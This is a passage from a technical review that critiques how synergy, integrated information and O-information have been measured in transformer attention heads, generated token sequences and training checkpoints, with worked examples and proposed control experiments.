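In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, this difference is highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends. The same pattern appears in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the parts measured were experts instead of heads. The paper calls the middle layers a synergistic core and compares them with the human brain, where earlier work had found synergy mainly in association areas and redundancy in sensory and motor areas. Untrained networks lack the pattern, so it comes from training.

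The synergy–redundancy rank is relative. Both rankings use the same set of numbers, so the difference between the two ranks, averaged over all heads, is zero in every model. Even a model in which every pair had far more synergy than redundancy would have heads that rank as redundant. The rank therefore cannot show that one model has more synergy than another. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, has less synergy per forward pass than an ordinary model, and they suggest testing this with the rank. The test would need the atoms themselves, and even these describe the relation between successive passes, not what happens inside one.

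Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, use the same time axis and the same measure of head activity on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They subtract each head's average Red→Red from its average Syn→Syn instead of using ranks. In Qwen3-8B, the synergistic heads concentrate in layers 11 to 23. The synergistic region begins earlier in Qwen3-4B, alternates with redundant heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and is broad and noisy in Gemma 3 12B. Zhang and colleagues count all of these results as support because the outermost layers are never the main location of synergy. This is a much weaker claim than that synergy forms a core in the middle layers, and many different profiles would satisfy it.

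They also treated whole layers as parts, representing each layer by the norm of what it adds to the residual stream. When they included only the block that processes each position separately, the profile of Qwen3-4B changed gradually with depth. When they added the contribution of attention, synergy was concentrated at intermediate depths. They take this as a sign that the two sublayers work together. The profile also depends on how one defines a layer's activity, even for the same model and time axis.

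### How a head can influence the next step

When a head in layer 3 processes a token, it adds its output to the residual stream at that position, where the output can affect all the layers above, including the keys and values they store. At the next token, heads in layer 4 and higher can read those keys and values, but heads in layer 3 cannot read the earlier output, because layer 3 computed its keys and values before that output was added. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a limitation of the architecture, since a layer can use only lower-level representations of the past even when higher-level ones already exist.

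Information in the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through the sampled token, which enters the bottom layer at the next step. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, or log₂(100,000).

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that the stored keys and values affect later computation. They skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt, restored it for generation, and found that later layers still behaved differently. Skipping interior layers generally had the largest effects. The skipped layer could have acted only through what the model had stored or through a token it had already chosen, so some of the difference may have come from changes in the sampled tokens.

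When the model reads a fixed text instead of generating one, a head cannot affect later tokens through sampling. Every remaining path to a later token leads to a higher layer, so a head cannot affect itself at any later token. ΦID uses four links between the present and the next step, from each head to itself and from each head to the other. If both heads are in the same layer, none of these links has a causal path. If they are in layers 3 and 20, only the link from layer 3 to layer 20 has one. Under the MMI rule, Red→Red is the smallest of the four links' values, so on a fixed text it cannot exceed the value of a link with no causal path. It must come entirely from the text and stored context that the heads share.

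Every norm, atom and rank is the same, apart from rounding, whether the model generates a response or rereads it as a fixed text. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the same model given the same tokens produces the same outputs. The recorded series therefore match even though the causal structure differs, since only during generation can activations at one position affect later ones through the sampled token. Similarly, a recurrent network and its unrolled copy have the same joint distributions despite their different causal structures.

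An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by changing one head's output at a single token and letting the model continue. If the software always picks the most probable token, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a change too small to alter that choice has no effect on the same head at the next step. A change that does alter the choice can affect every layer at once. A head therefore influences its own next output only by changing which token is picked, and most heads at most tokens probably don't.

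Tirosh and colleagues built a model, LIFT, that passes more information from the top layer back to the bottom. Along with each new token, the bottom layer receives the previous step's probabilities for the most likely tokens. They tested two-layer models on a task that requires keeping track of five objects as they are repeatedly reordered. An ordinary transformer performed at chance from 12 reorderings onwards, even after eight times the usual amount of training, while LIFT solved sequences of 12. In such a model, a head can influence itself at the next step even when it doesn't change which token is sampled, so generation steps are more like the time steps of a recurrent network.

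Using whole generation steps as time also hides the order of events within a pass. ΦID treats heads in layers 3 and 20 as simultaneous, although layer 3 acts first and layer 20 uses its output. For example, the layer-3 head's norm might follow a slowly changing property of the text, with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and contribute half the variance of the layer-20 head's norm within the same pass. The layer-20 head's current norm then correlates at 0.64 with the layer-3 head's next norm, which gives 0.26 nats of mutual information. An analyst could mistake this for information flowing from layer 20 down to layer 3, which is impossible when the text is fixed.

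### Synergy between heads that only follow the text

Because the text reaches every head, two heads can have related activity without influencing each other. A simple model shows how ΦID classifies such heads. Let each norm be the sum of a slow signal that both heads follow and a slow signal of the head's own. All signals are Gaussian, independent of one another, and have the autocorrelation ρ. If the common signal supplies a share s of each norm's variance, the norms correlate at s at any one token. Write J(r) = −½ ln(1 − r²) for the information between two Gaussian variables with correlation r. Under the MMI rule, which Zhang and colleagues use and which Riedl and Rosas report for the main study too, the atoms are

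Red→Red = J(ρs),

Syn→Syn = 2J(ρ) − J(ρs).

The last two rows of the table describe a different case, in which the norms have no memory but vary with unit variance around a mean that shifts between +1 and −1 during the response.

| Two heads, neither of which influences the other | Syn→Syn (nats) | Red→Red (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slow signals, autocorrelation 0.9 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Half the variance in common, autocorrelation 0.9 | 1.55 | 0.11 |
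| Nine-tenths in common, autocorrelation 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Half the variance in common, autocorrelation 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No memory, means shift at the same moments | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| No memory, means shift at unrelated moments | 0.29 | 0 |

Heads that follow different aspects of the text come out as synergistic, and heads that follow the same aspect as more redundant. If all heads are equally persistent, ranking them by synergy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by redundancy, and both rankings depend only on how strongly a head's norm correlates with the other heads' norms at the same token. The inverted U would mean that heads in the middle layers follow more varied aspects of the text than heads near the input or output. This would be a real, learned property of the network and would explain why untrained networks lack the pattern, but it would not mean that the heads integrate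 information over time.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built two networks with the heads as nodes, weighting the connections by synergy in one and by redundancy in the other. The synergy network has higher global efficiency, meaning that short paths connect its nodes, while the redundancy network has higher modularity, meaning that it falls into clusters. The team sees this as another parallel with the brain, but the same arithmetic could explain it. In the slow-signal model, the synergy of a pair is a constant minus its redundancy. If redundancy is concentrated within clusters, synergy must be strongest between them, which favours short paths across the whole network. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast but do not use it as primary evidence, because it depends on how they constructed the graphs.

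The attention formula also makes a head's output persist from one token to the next. The output is an average over stored values, and each step adds only one new value. If a head attends evenly to 50 tokens, the next token receives an attention weight of only 1/51. If the values were independent single numbers, successive averages would correlate across texts at √(50/51), or about 0.99. This persistence arises because the two averages share nearly all their values, not because the head's previous output affects the next one. It grows as the response gets longer, so the rule that relates a head's present norm to its next one can change along the response even though the model's weights are fixed.

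Attention heads that differ in persistence are hard to compare, because the balance between the atoms depends on the total information. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) vary the noise in a system where two correlated sources drive a target in a fixed way. At their lowest noise level, the MMI rule gives 0.78 nats of synergy and 0.61 nats of redundancy. With 100 times the noise variance, it gives 0.02 and 0.05 nats, so redundancy now exceeds synergy. Dividing by the total information does not prevent this reversal. Liardi and colleagues instead compare each atom with its values in random systems that have the same total information. Applying their method to attention heads would show whether middle-layer pairs are unusually synergistic or just more predictable.

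The series are also short. A response of 100 tokens gives 99 pairs of successive states, and these are far from independent if the norms change slowly. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, two unrelated series of this length provide about as much evidence about their correlation as ten independent observations, so the measured correlation would typically be off by about 0.3. Averaging over many responses reduces random errors, but some bias remains if the analyst estimates the atoms separately for each response, because chance correlations of either sign count as information. Zhang and colleagues accept series with as few as five time steps, although a Gaussian estimate for a pair of heads at two moments has to fit ten variances and covariances.

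Each calculation uses two norms, whereas the complete state is the whole text so far. A head's output can have the same norm at two tokens even if its content is entirely different, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They measure the norm before the output passes through the weights that write it into the residual stream, so a large norm doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution.

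The Gaussian estimator that Zhang and colleagues use would miss parity-like synergy. Norms also fit a Gaussian poorly, since they cannot be negative and may be skewed. Experts fit even less well because each acts only on the tokens routed to it. For non-Gaussian activations, Riedl and Rosas recommend transforming the data first or using an estimator that assumes no particular distribution, and reporting how the results vary with sample size.

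### Removing and retraining the heads

A defender of the ranking can reply that interventions show these heads are important, whether or not the time axis is sound. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed from those of the intact model. In all four models they tested, including the mixture-of-experts model, the predictions changed more when they removed the most synergistic parts first than when they removed parts in random order.

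They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on GSM8K fell faster when they removed synergistic heads before redundant ones.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half produced the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage in Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples) was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant heads. Under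 supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, the three selections did not differ significantly.

The value of g can be large even when the gain in accuracy is small, because it also grows when the runs vary little. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads is only moderately well supported. The advantage over redundant heads is clear. The reported score for each run is the best of six checkpoints on the same benchmark, which raises the scores in every condition and may favour a condition whose accuracy fluctuates more.

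These results are good evidence that the ranking picks out useful heads, but they do not show why. The most synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, while a random selection comes from the whole network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe random controls matched by layer, so a rule that chose middle-layer heads might do as well. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers when they removed heads, which controls for depth only at the two ends of the network. A better control would replace each synergistic head with a random head from the same layer.

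The removals also do not test an effect from one token to the next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave the damaged model the tokens that the intact model had generated, so that differences in the text would not accumulate. This meant that the damage could not affect later passes by changing the sampled tokens. The heads stayed switched off throughout the response, so the measured change combines their influence within each pass with their influence on later passes through stored keys and values.

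Showing synergy by intervention requires removing heads separately and together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to ten heads of GPT-2 in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Among the 45 pairs, the strongest synergy is between induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and heads that suppress the wrong name, with average scores of 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Three other heads have almost no effect when the experimenter intervenes on them alone but contribute substantially in pairs. These results are evidence that heads act jointly within a prediction, and they don't depend on a lag between tokens.

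Riedl and Rosas accept that removing the synergistic heads gives causal evidence that they matter, but warn that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention. They add that a joint pattern in a system's behaviour need not come from a mechanism that acts on several parts jointly. For example, two heads that follow unrelated slow signals may both be indispensable to the model and have high Syn→Syn as a pair without either one affecting the other.

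### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most direct comparison would be between text that a model generates and text that it only reads. The text it reads cannot be its own response, because rereading that gives the same values. An analyst could have two models each write a set of responses and then have both models read both sets. If the ranking of a model's heads stays the same on the other model's text, the pattern does not depend on whether the model chose the tokens. If the ranking changes, the cause could still be a difference in style or subject, so the responses should be of the same length and answer the same prompts. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) already records neuron activity while a model processes a given text token by token, and uses the correlations between neurons to estimate how well the model predicts that text, but it does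 not apply ΦID.

Another comparison would use responses with their tokens in random order, which keeps the vocabulary and the growing store of keys and values but destroys sentence structure. If the inverted U still appeared, it could not depend on heads following an argument or a story. If it disappeared, it would depend on ordered language, though this alone would not show that heads influence one another. Shuffling the recorded norms afterwards is a different test. It leaves the activations unchanged and removes only their order, so any remaining synergy would be an estimation error.

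Longer lags would test the slow-signal explanation more directly than synergy in general. In the model above, a lag of ℓ steps replaces ρ with ρ^ℓ. Both atoms shrink, but a pair with less in common still has more synergy and less redundancy, so the ranking should change little between a lag of one token and a lag of ten. An unchanged profile would not be evidence of interaction, but a very different one would mean that heads differ in persistence or that something else is involved. A check that needs less computation is to rank the heads by how weakly their norms correlate with those of the other heads at the same token. If this ranking reproduces the inverted U, ΦID adds little to an ordinary correlation.

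On a fixed text, a head in layer 20 cannot influence a head in layer 3 at the next token, so any information between them in that direction must come from common causes. An analyst could use this information as a control, subtracting it from the information in the opposite direction to estimate how much passes up through the stored keys and values. The estimate would be rough, because common causes may not contribute equally in both directions.

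Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none of these comparisons, and no later study of attention heads appears to have run them. A causal test would overwrite the outputs of two heads at one token of a fixed text, separately and then together, and record how heads in higher layers respond at the next token. If changing both heads together had an effect that the separate changes could not explain, the pair would be acting synergistically from one token to the next.

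## Integrated information computed on token sequences

The studies of attention heads compared two heads at a time, but integrated information is a property of a whole system. Computing it from one token to the next requires defining the system's state at each token. Researchers have used the sampled token itself as the state, and two other studies used a few binary units derived from the model's activations.

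### The sampled token as the state

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, start from the premise that integrated information requires a system that updates its state from its previous state. A forward pass has no such update, so in their view φ is not computable for a transformer alone. Generation does provide a sequence of states, because the software samples a token and adds it to the next input. They define the state as

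s_t = Sample( Transformer(x_t) ),

where x_t is the text so far and s_t becomes part of x_t+1. They then use a whole-minus-sum measure with two parts, M¹ and M²:

Φ̂ = I(S_t−1 ; S_t) − Σ_k I(M^k_t−1 ; M^k_t),

evaluated at the division into parts that makes Φ̂ smallest. Their aim is to find out whether a future superintelligent model could raise its own Φ̂ while still performing well on the task that people set it. They measure performance by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

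To connect the two quantities, they replace the earlier state with all the preceding text, X_<t, and the later state with the next token, X_t. If Φ̂ is far above zero, they argue, the whole carries far more information than the parts, so the subtracted sum is negligible and

Φ̂ ≈ I(X_<t ; X_t) = H(X_t) − log(perplexity).

H(X_t) is the entropy of the next token when the preceding text is unknown. It does not depend on the model if the collection of texts is fixed, so a higher Φ̂ would mean a lower perplexity. The paper's formulas for perplexity and mutual information each have a sign reversed, but the errors cancel.

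A large Φ̂ does not justify the approximation. If the whole carries 100 bits and the parts carry 50 in total, Φ̂ is 50 bits, only half the mutual information. When Miyanishi and Mitani trained GPT-2 Medium for one epoch on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Φ̂ was negative. The subtracted sum, which the approximation treats as negligible, was therefore larger than the mutual information.

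Without the assumption, better prediction can raise or lower Φ̂. Suppose each token has two binary features that always agree, and the next token repeats them with probability 0.9. The whole token provides 0.53 bits of information about the next token, and so does each feature alone, so Φ̂ is 0.53 − 1.06 = −0.53 bits. If the probability rises to 0.98, perplexity improves from 1.38 to 1.10, but Φ̂ falls to −0.86 bits. The approximation is exact when no part predicts anything alone, as in the parity example.

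Across training batches, Miyanishi and Mitani report a slope of −0.92 between the logarithms of perplexity and Φ̂. They do not explain how they took the logarithm of negative Φ̂ values, which have no real logarithm. If they used the absolute value, Φ̂ became more negative as prediction improved, as in the example above and contrary to the derivation. If they took the logarithm of perplexity only, the slope is close to the −1 that the derivation predicts. But the fitted intercept of −2.90 would then represent H(X_t) minus the subtracted sum, so the sum would exceed the token's entropy and could not be neglected.

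The correlation is also weak evidence because the training loss included both quantities and the correlation was computed across training batches, not tokens. Miyanishi and Mitani add a Granger test "without lag", which uses no earlier values and so only confirms that the two quantities are related within a batch.

They interpret the negative Φ̂ as a lack of cause-effect power, perhaps due to GPT-2's small size. But a system with little influence on its own future would have a Φ̂ near zero, while a clearly negative value points to redundancy between the parts. Choosing the division with the lowest value makes a negative result even more likely.

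The derivation also uses a whole text as the earlier state and a single token as the later one, so a part of one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Miyanishi and Mitani do not explain what the two parts of a token are. Using the same kind of state at both moments raises other problems. Using single tokens would leave the rest of the context out of the measure. If both states were whole texts, the later text would contain the earlier one, so their mutual information would equal the entropy of the earlier text regardless of how the model chooses its next token.

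### Activations reduced to four binary units

In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) tested whether better answers to theory-of-mind tests produced higher integrated information in language models' activations. These tests measure how well someone infers what other people believe or intend. Li ran answers written by people through four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Mistral.

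Li compares the model's vector for each answer token with its vectors for the tokens of the test question, then replaces that vector with a weighted average of the question's vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each average from 4,096 or 8,192 coordinates to four. Each of the four becomes 1 if it is above its mean and 0 otherwise, which gives 16 possible states. Li then counts the transitions between states from one token to the next, which produces a 16 × 16 table. Standard software uses this table to compute φ for each state under IIT 3.0 and 4.0, and Li averages the results, weighting each state by how often it occurs.

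Time here is the order of tokens in a finished text, which the model processes without sampling any tokens. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) distinguish three orderings in a transformer: its layers, its input positions and its autoregressive steps, which are successive runs of the network. The last two usually coincide when a transformer generates text, but it can process all the positions of a given text in parallel. In that case, Li's "now" and "next" are neighbouring positions in a single pass.

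A single answer is too short to fill the 256 entries of the transition table, so Li joined answers end to end, adding versions rewritten by other language models where necessary. The resulting series had up to about 1,000 tokens, which still gives only about four transitions per entry. IIT also requires the Markov property, so Li searched random combinations of answers and kept those for which a statistical test did not reject that property at the 5% level. But detecting longer memory requires comparing up to 16³ = 4,096 sequences of three states, so a series of this length can pass the test because it is too short.

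Li set three criteria for a possible sign of consciousness:

- Better answers have a higher average φ for more than 80% of the questions in a task.
- The difference in φ between scores is statistically significant.
- Measures from IIT predict the scores better than a simple description of the same series, built from its first and last vectors.

The main analysis repeated a temporal permutation ten times. No case met all three criteria, although a few met the first two. The simple description usually predicted the scores better than φ did. Li concludes that the representations show no statistically significant signs of consciousness, and adds that even a case meeting every criterion would not show that the model was conscious.

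The temporal permutation reorders the answers but leaves the tokens within each answer in place. Apart from possibly changing which answers the search selects, it alters only the transitions between answers, so it cannot show whether φ depends on token order. Shuffling the tokens within answers, before or after the model reads them, would test that.

In a separate spatial permutation, Li shuffled the coordinates of the vectors. Two cases then met all three criteria, which Li treats as a tentative sign worth following up. Both come from the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B on the same task and differ only in which part of the question received more weight. Li examined hundreds of combinations of model, layer, task and version of the theory, so a few successes could occur by chance.

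Another reason for caution is that PCA finds the same components whatever the order of the coordinates, apart from possible swaps of 0 and 1. If Li applied one reordering to all the tokens in a series, φ could not change, so the difference from the main analysis would have to come from the random search for suitable series, which was part of both procedures.

### Transition tables as a training reward

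Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, adapt Li's method to model-generated text. They treat each output token as the current state, reduce its vector into three to six binary units, and build a table by counting transitions between consecutive tokens. They use this table to reward the model during reinforcement learning, but do not claim that this makes the model conscious.

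With their computing resources, φ was feasible for at most three units, and rewarding it did not shorten answers more than in the baseline run. Their main results use intrinsic information instead, a quantity that IIT computes before it tests for integration. For a current state s and a next state e it is

p(e|s) × log[ p(e|s) / p(e) ],

where p(e) is the average probability of e over all current states. They select the e with the highest value, do the same for the preceding state, and add the two. A token scores highly when its state has one likely predecessor and one likely successor. This does not require the units to act together, so the results do not concern integration.

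The reward, combined with one for correct answers, made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model more concise. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its average output became 31% shorter, falling from 5,753 to 3,988 tokens, while accuracy rose from 17% to 23%. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised accuracy to 40%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the shortest outputs were 27% shorter than the original model's, with the same accuracy of 89%.

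How much the outputs shrink depends on which tokens go into the table. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, outputs became about 60% shorter when each answer had its own table and over 30% shorter when answers to the same prompt shared one. When a whole batch shared a table, outputs became about 5% longer. A table based on few tokens makes the process look more deterministic than it is, because a state that occurs once has only one observed successor. The reward may therefore partly reflect small sample size, but that alone doesn't explain why the model learned to write less.

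Akbari and colleagues also tried larger states, such as blocks of four tokens, which turn an output of 200 tokens into 50 states. This makes each time step four times as long and leaves a quarter as many transitions for the table.

### Text, activations and cache as the state

An analyst who wants a complete state on the token axis has three main candidates.

| State | Is it complete? | Where is the sampling step? | Main difficulty |
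|---|---|---|---|
| All text in the context window | Yes, with fixed weights and a fixed sampling rule | Inside | States do not recur while the text grows |
| Activations at the latest position | No, because later passes also read the cache | Outside | Influences from earlier positions are missing |
| Full cache with the newest token | Yes | Inside | Old entries never change |

The context window is the stretch of text a model can process at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains (2024)* shows that any autoregressive model with a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are texts. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves that the chain's transition law is the same at every step. Each step includes a whole forward pass and the choice of a token, so the law includes sampling. If the software always picks the most probable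 token, the law is deterministic and all uncertainty comes from the prompt.

"Text" has to include any reasoning or instructions that the user does not see. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". One version answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, then "higher" to 70, though no number fits all three answers. An ordinary transformer cannot store a number that the text does not determine. Another version wrote 42 in its reasoning and still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. A complete state contains everything relevant to the next step, but the model may still use that information incorrectly.

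The text is complete but unsuitable for a transition table. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about 10^4,814 full windows, and a growing text never returns to an earlier state. Treating token positions as the parts also causes a problem. Until the window is full, each position keeps its token, which ΦID would count as storage. Once the window starts to slide, each position receives its neighbour's token, which ΦID would count as transfer even though the tokens themselves have not changed, as in the example of the two coins with swapped labels.

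The activations at one position are closest to what Li and Akbari and colleagues used. These activations leave out the cache. The last position's vector still identifies the whole text, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, but four binary units cannot preserve that information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* offers a way to test whether such a coarse description is incomplete. It sorts activations into categories and estimates how much information the preceding 15 positions add about the next-token decision once the last position is known.

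When a model generates text, it samples a token between one set of activations and the next. The recorded variables don't include this sampling, so its randomness appears as noise in the transition table. In Li's data, the tokens come from answers written by people, so the table mixes their choice of words with the model's response to those words.

Pakniyat proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine both the next cache and the probabilities of the following token. If the state includes the newest token, sampling happens inside the system. *Bottlenecked Transformers (2025)* treats the token as an input to the cache, which puts sampling outside the system.

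The text and the cache are equivalent in ordinary use but differ under intervention. An experimenter can overwrite a cached value without changing any token, and the text then no longer determines what follows. The two can also differ when the context window slides, because keys and values computed earlier may retain traces of tokens that have since left the window, unless the software recomputes them.

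In the smallest GPT-2, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, or about 19 million for a full window. Because old entries stay fixed, most of the information the cache carries about its own next state comes from copying. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that limits the cache to a fixed size by discarding entries, and in some cases it nearly matches the full model with an eighth of the original cache. A fixed-size cache keeps the number of variables constant, but a measure such as Φ_WMS also requires each entry to keep its identity from one step to the next.

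### Whether fed-back text counts as internal causation

Even with a complete state, the transitions may not be the kind IIT requires, in which a system makes a difference to itself. Miyanishi and Mitani call their own Φ̂ "superficial" for two reasons. A sampled token has to become an input before it can affect the next step, whereas a brain state acts directly within the brain. The transformer and the sampling method are also separate components that can be separated without disrupting either. *Deanthropomorphising NLP (2022)* likewise denies that generation is integrated, because the blocks can exchange little information, lack recurrent connections and run on modular hardware.

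The best reply is to treat the sampling software, the text and the cache as part of the system. The output then returns to the network that produced it, so the argument that gives φ = 0 for a purely feedforward network no longer applies. Changing one token can change every later pass, which is an effect in the interventional sense. Recurrent networks also take their last state as an input, and Oren and colleagues describe transformers as recurrent networks whose state is the growing cache. *Is GPT-4 conscious? (2024)* similarly argues that a model completes a cycle in the larger system when it writes to an external memory and reads it back.

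Mozer and colleagues note that the fed-back text is also the only route from deep layers back to shallow ones, which the cache does not provide. The separability of the sampler does not settle the matter either, because IIT measures how much a cut changes a system's transitions, and cutting the sampler off from the transformer would make the next token independent of the text.

This reply shows that a loop exists, but not that a φ computed from tokens is the φ of the machine. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues define the transition table by manipulating and observing physical units. They describe a computer of 117 units that reproduces the state sequence of an integrated four-unit system, taking eight updates for each step of the original. The computer as a whole has φ = 0 and splits into 24 small systems. A table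 of the simulated states would be identical to the original system's, so it could not reveal this difference.

A defender of the token-based measures can reject IIT's focus on physical units and study the software's organisation instead. The measures would then describe how integrated a computation is, without IIT's claim about what the hardware is. Within IIT, the analyst also cannot choose the time step freely. Marshall and colleagues allow units that update only once in several hardware steps, but the correct units and time step are those that give the highest φ. One token per step would be the right time axis only if it met that criterion.

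## Training steps as time

A network's weights stay fixed while an input passes through its layers and while the network generates tokens, but each training update changes them. The sequence of updates therefore gives researchers another ordering to use as time. Most researchers compute a measure at each checkpoint and plot the values over training. The alternative is to treat the weights as the system's state and each update as the step from "now" to "next".

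### One value for each checkpoint

Rajpal and Goodman's Ψ, which falls and then rises over training, and the EI that Marrow and colleagues followed each have one value per epoch. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) used a measure that has no time step. Their network has one hidden layer of 250 neurons and learns addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around so that 60 + 50 is 13. It trains on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums. Networks often show grokking, or delayed generalisation, on this task.

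At each checkpoint, Clauw and colleagues recorded the hidden neurons' activations across the sums and grouped the neurons into 10 clusters with similar activations. They then calculated the O-information of groups of clusters. For n variables Z₁, …, Z_n, written together as Z, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ_j [ H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j) ],

where H is entropy. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. For three independent fair bits, Ω is 0. If all three are copies of one bit, it is 1 bit. If the third is the parity of the other two, it is −1 bit. Clauw and colleagues searched all groups of clusters and took the lowest Ω as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Their Gaussian estimator relies on correlations between pairs, so it would give the parity example a value of 0.

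They trained five networks per setting. With low weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, they distinguish five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Test loss peaks, synergistic group grows |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Smaller peak in test loss, synergistic group shrinks |
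| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | Synergistic group grows again |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

With higher weight decay, emergence leads straight to decoupling, and the network generalises sooner.

All the variables in Ω come from a single checkpoint, and their probabilities come from the different sums that the network processes. Shuffling the checkpoints would leave every value unchanged. The measure therefore needs no lag, complete state or fixed transition law. It also cannot establish causal emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, because their definition requires two distinct times. Clauw and colleagues use "emergence" to mean a period in which synergy among the hidden clusters rises.

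Clauw and colleagues make only one claim about prediction across training, that an early peak in synergy may indicate that grokking will follow. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 and 2 had such a peak and later grokked, while networks with weight decay of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and never did. Varying the size of the initial weights gave a similar contrast. The comparison covers a handful of settings, some so extreme that the training loss or the size of the weights might separate them just as early. Clauw and colleagues say the claim needs more models and statistical tests.

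They also trained the most synergistic neurons alone, with all the others set to zero. With weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. But in the settings with a clear emergence phase, the remaining neurons did not do much worse, so the experiment is only weak evidence that synergy causes generalisation.

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, found that generalisation coincided with redundancy instead. Their classifier is a chain of small tensors, a design borrowed from quantum physics, and it scores each input for three classes. On small pictures of clothing, the O-information among the three scores jumped from negative to positive around the eighth or ninth training sweep, as the classifier began to recognise new images. On satellite data, which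 it overfitted, the value stayed negative. The two studies are compatible, because one measured hidden clusters and the other measured outputs, but they show that a change towards synergy is not a general sign of generalisation.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, by how synergistic they are. At the earliest checkpoints, the ranks show no pattern across layers. The inverted U, with the most synergistic heads in the middle layers, appears gradually and then stabilises, which confirms that training produces it. Within each checkpoint, the calculation compares states at one generated token with states at the next, so no pair of states spans two checkpoints.

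They suggest that the pattern may be a marker of learned competence. One training run cannot establish this, because many properties of a network change as it improves. The input text also changes, because each checkpoint processes the responses it generates, and early checkpoints generate poor text. The heads in early checkpoints may lack the pattern partly because that text has little structure. Running every checkpoint on the final model's responses would remove this difference. The ranks are relative, so the curves cannot show whether total synergy has grown.

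### The weights as the state

To measure prediction from one training step to another, the analyst has to describe training as a system with states and transitions. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, do this for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. With a fixed learning rate η, the state is the list of weights θ, and

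θ_t+1 = θ_t − η ∇L_B(θ_t),

where ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples. With momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, the state also includes a velocity for every weight. Two networks with the same weights but opposite velocities move apart at the next step, so the weights alone would be an incomplete state. AdamW, the optimiser that Clauw and colleagues used, keeps two running averages per weight, which makes the state three times as large as the network.

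A distribution over states generally has to come from many runs because, as Karlov and Kravatskiy note, a single run may pass through a region only once. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained a digit classifier with about 50,000 weights from 50 random starting points, with five slightly perturbed copies of each. That was enough runs for their aim of measuring how quickly nearby trajectories separate.

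Fifty independent runs would be far too few to estimate Ψ. Even if a weight has no relation to the later value of the macro-variable V, the correlation estimated from 50 runs will rarely be exactly zero, and a Gaussian estimator converts it into about 0.01 nats of mutual information on average. Summed over 50,000 weights, the subtracted term would exceed 500 nats by chance alone. Reducing the total error to 1 nat would take about 25,000 runs.

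Parts of a network are also harder to match across runs that begin from different starting points. Hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a weight in the same position may have different roles in different runs. An analyst could instead start many runs from a single checkpoint and give each a different order of examples, which would keep the roles aligned at least for a while.

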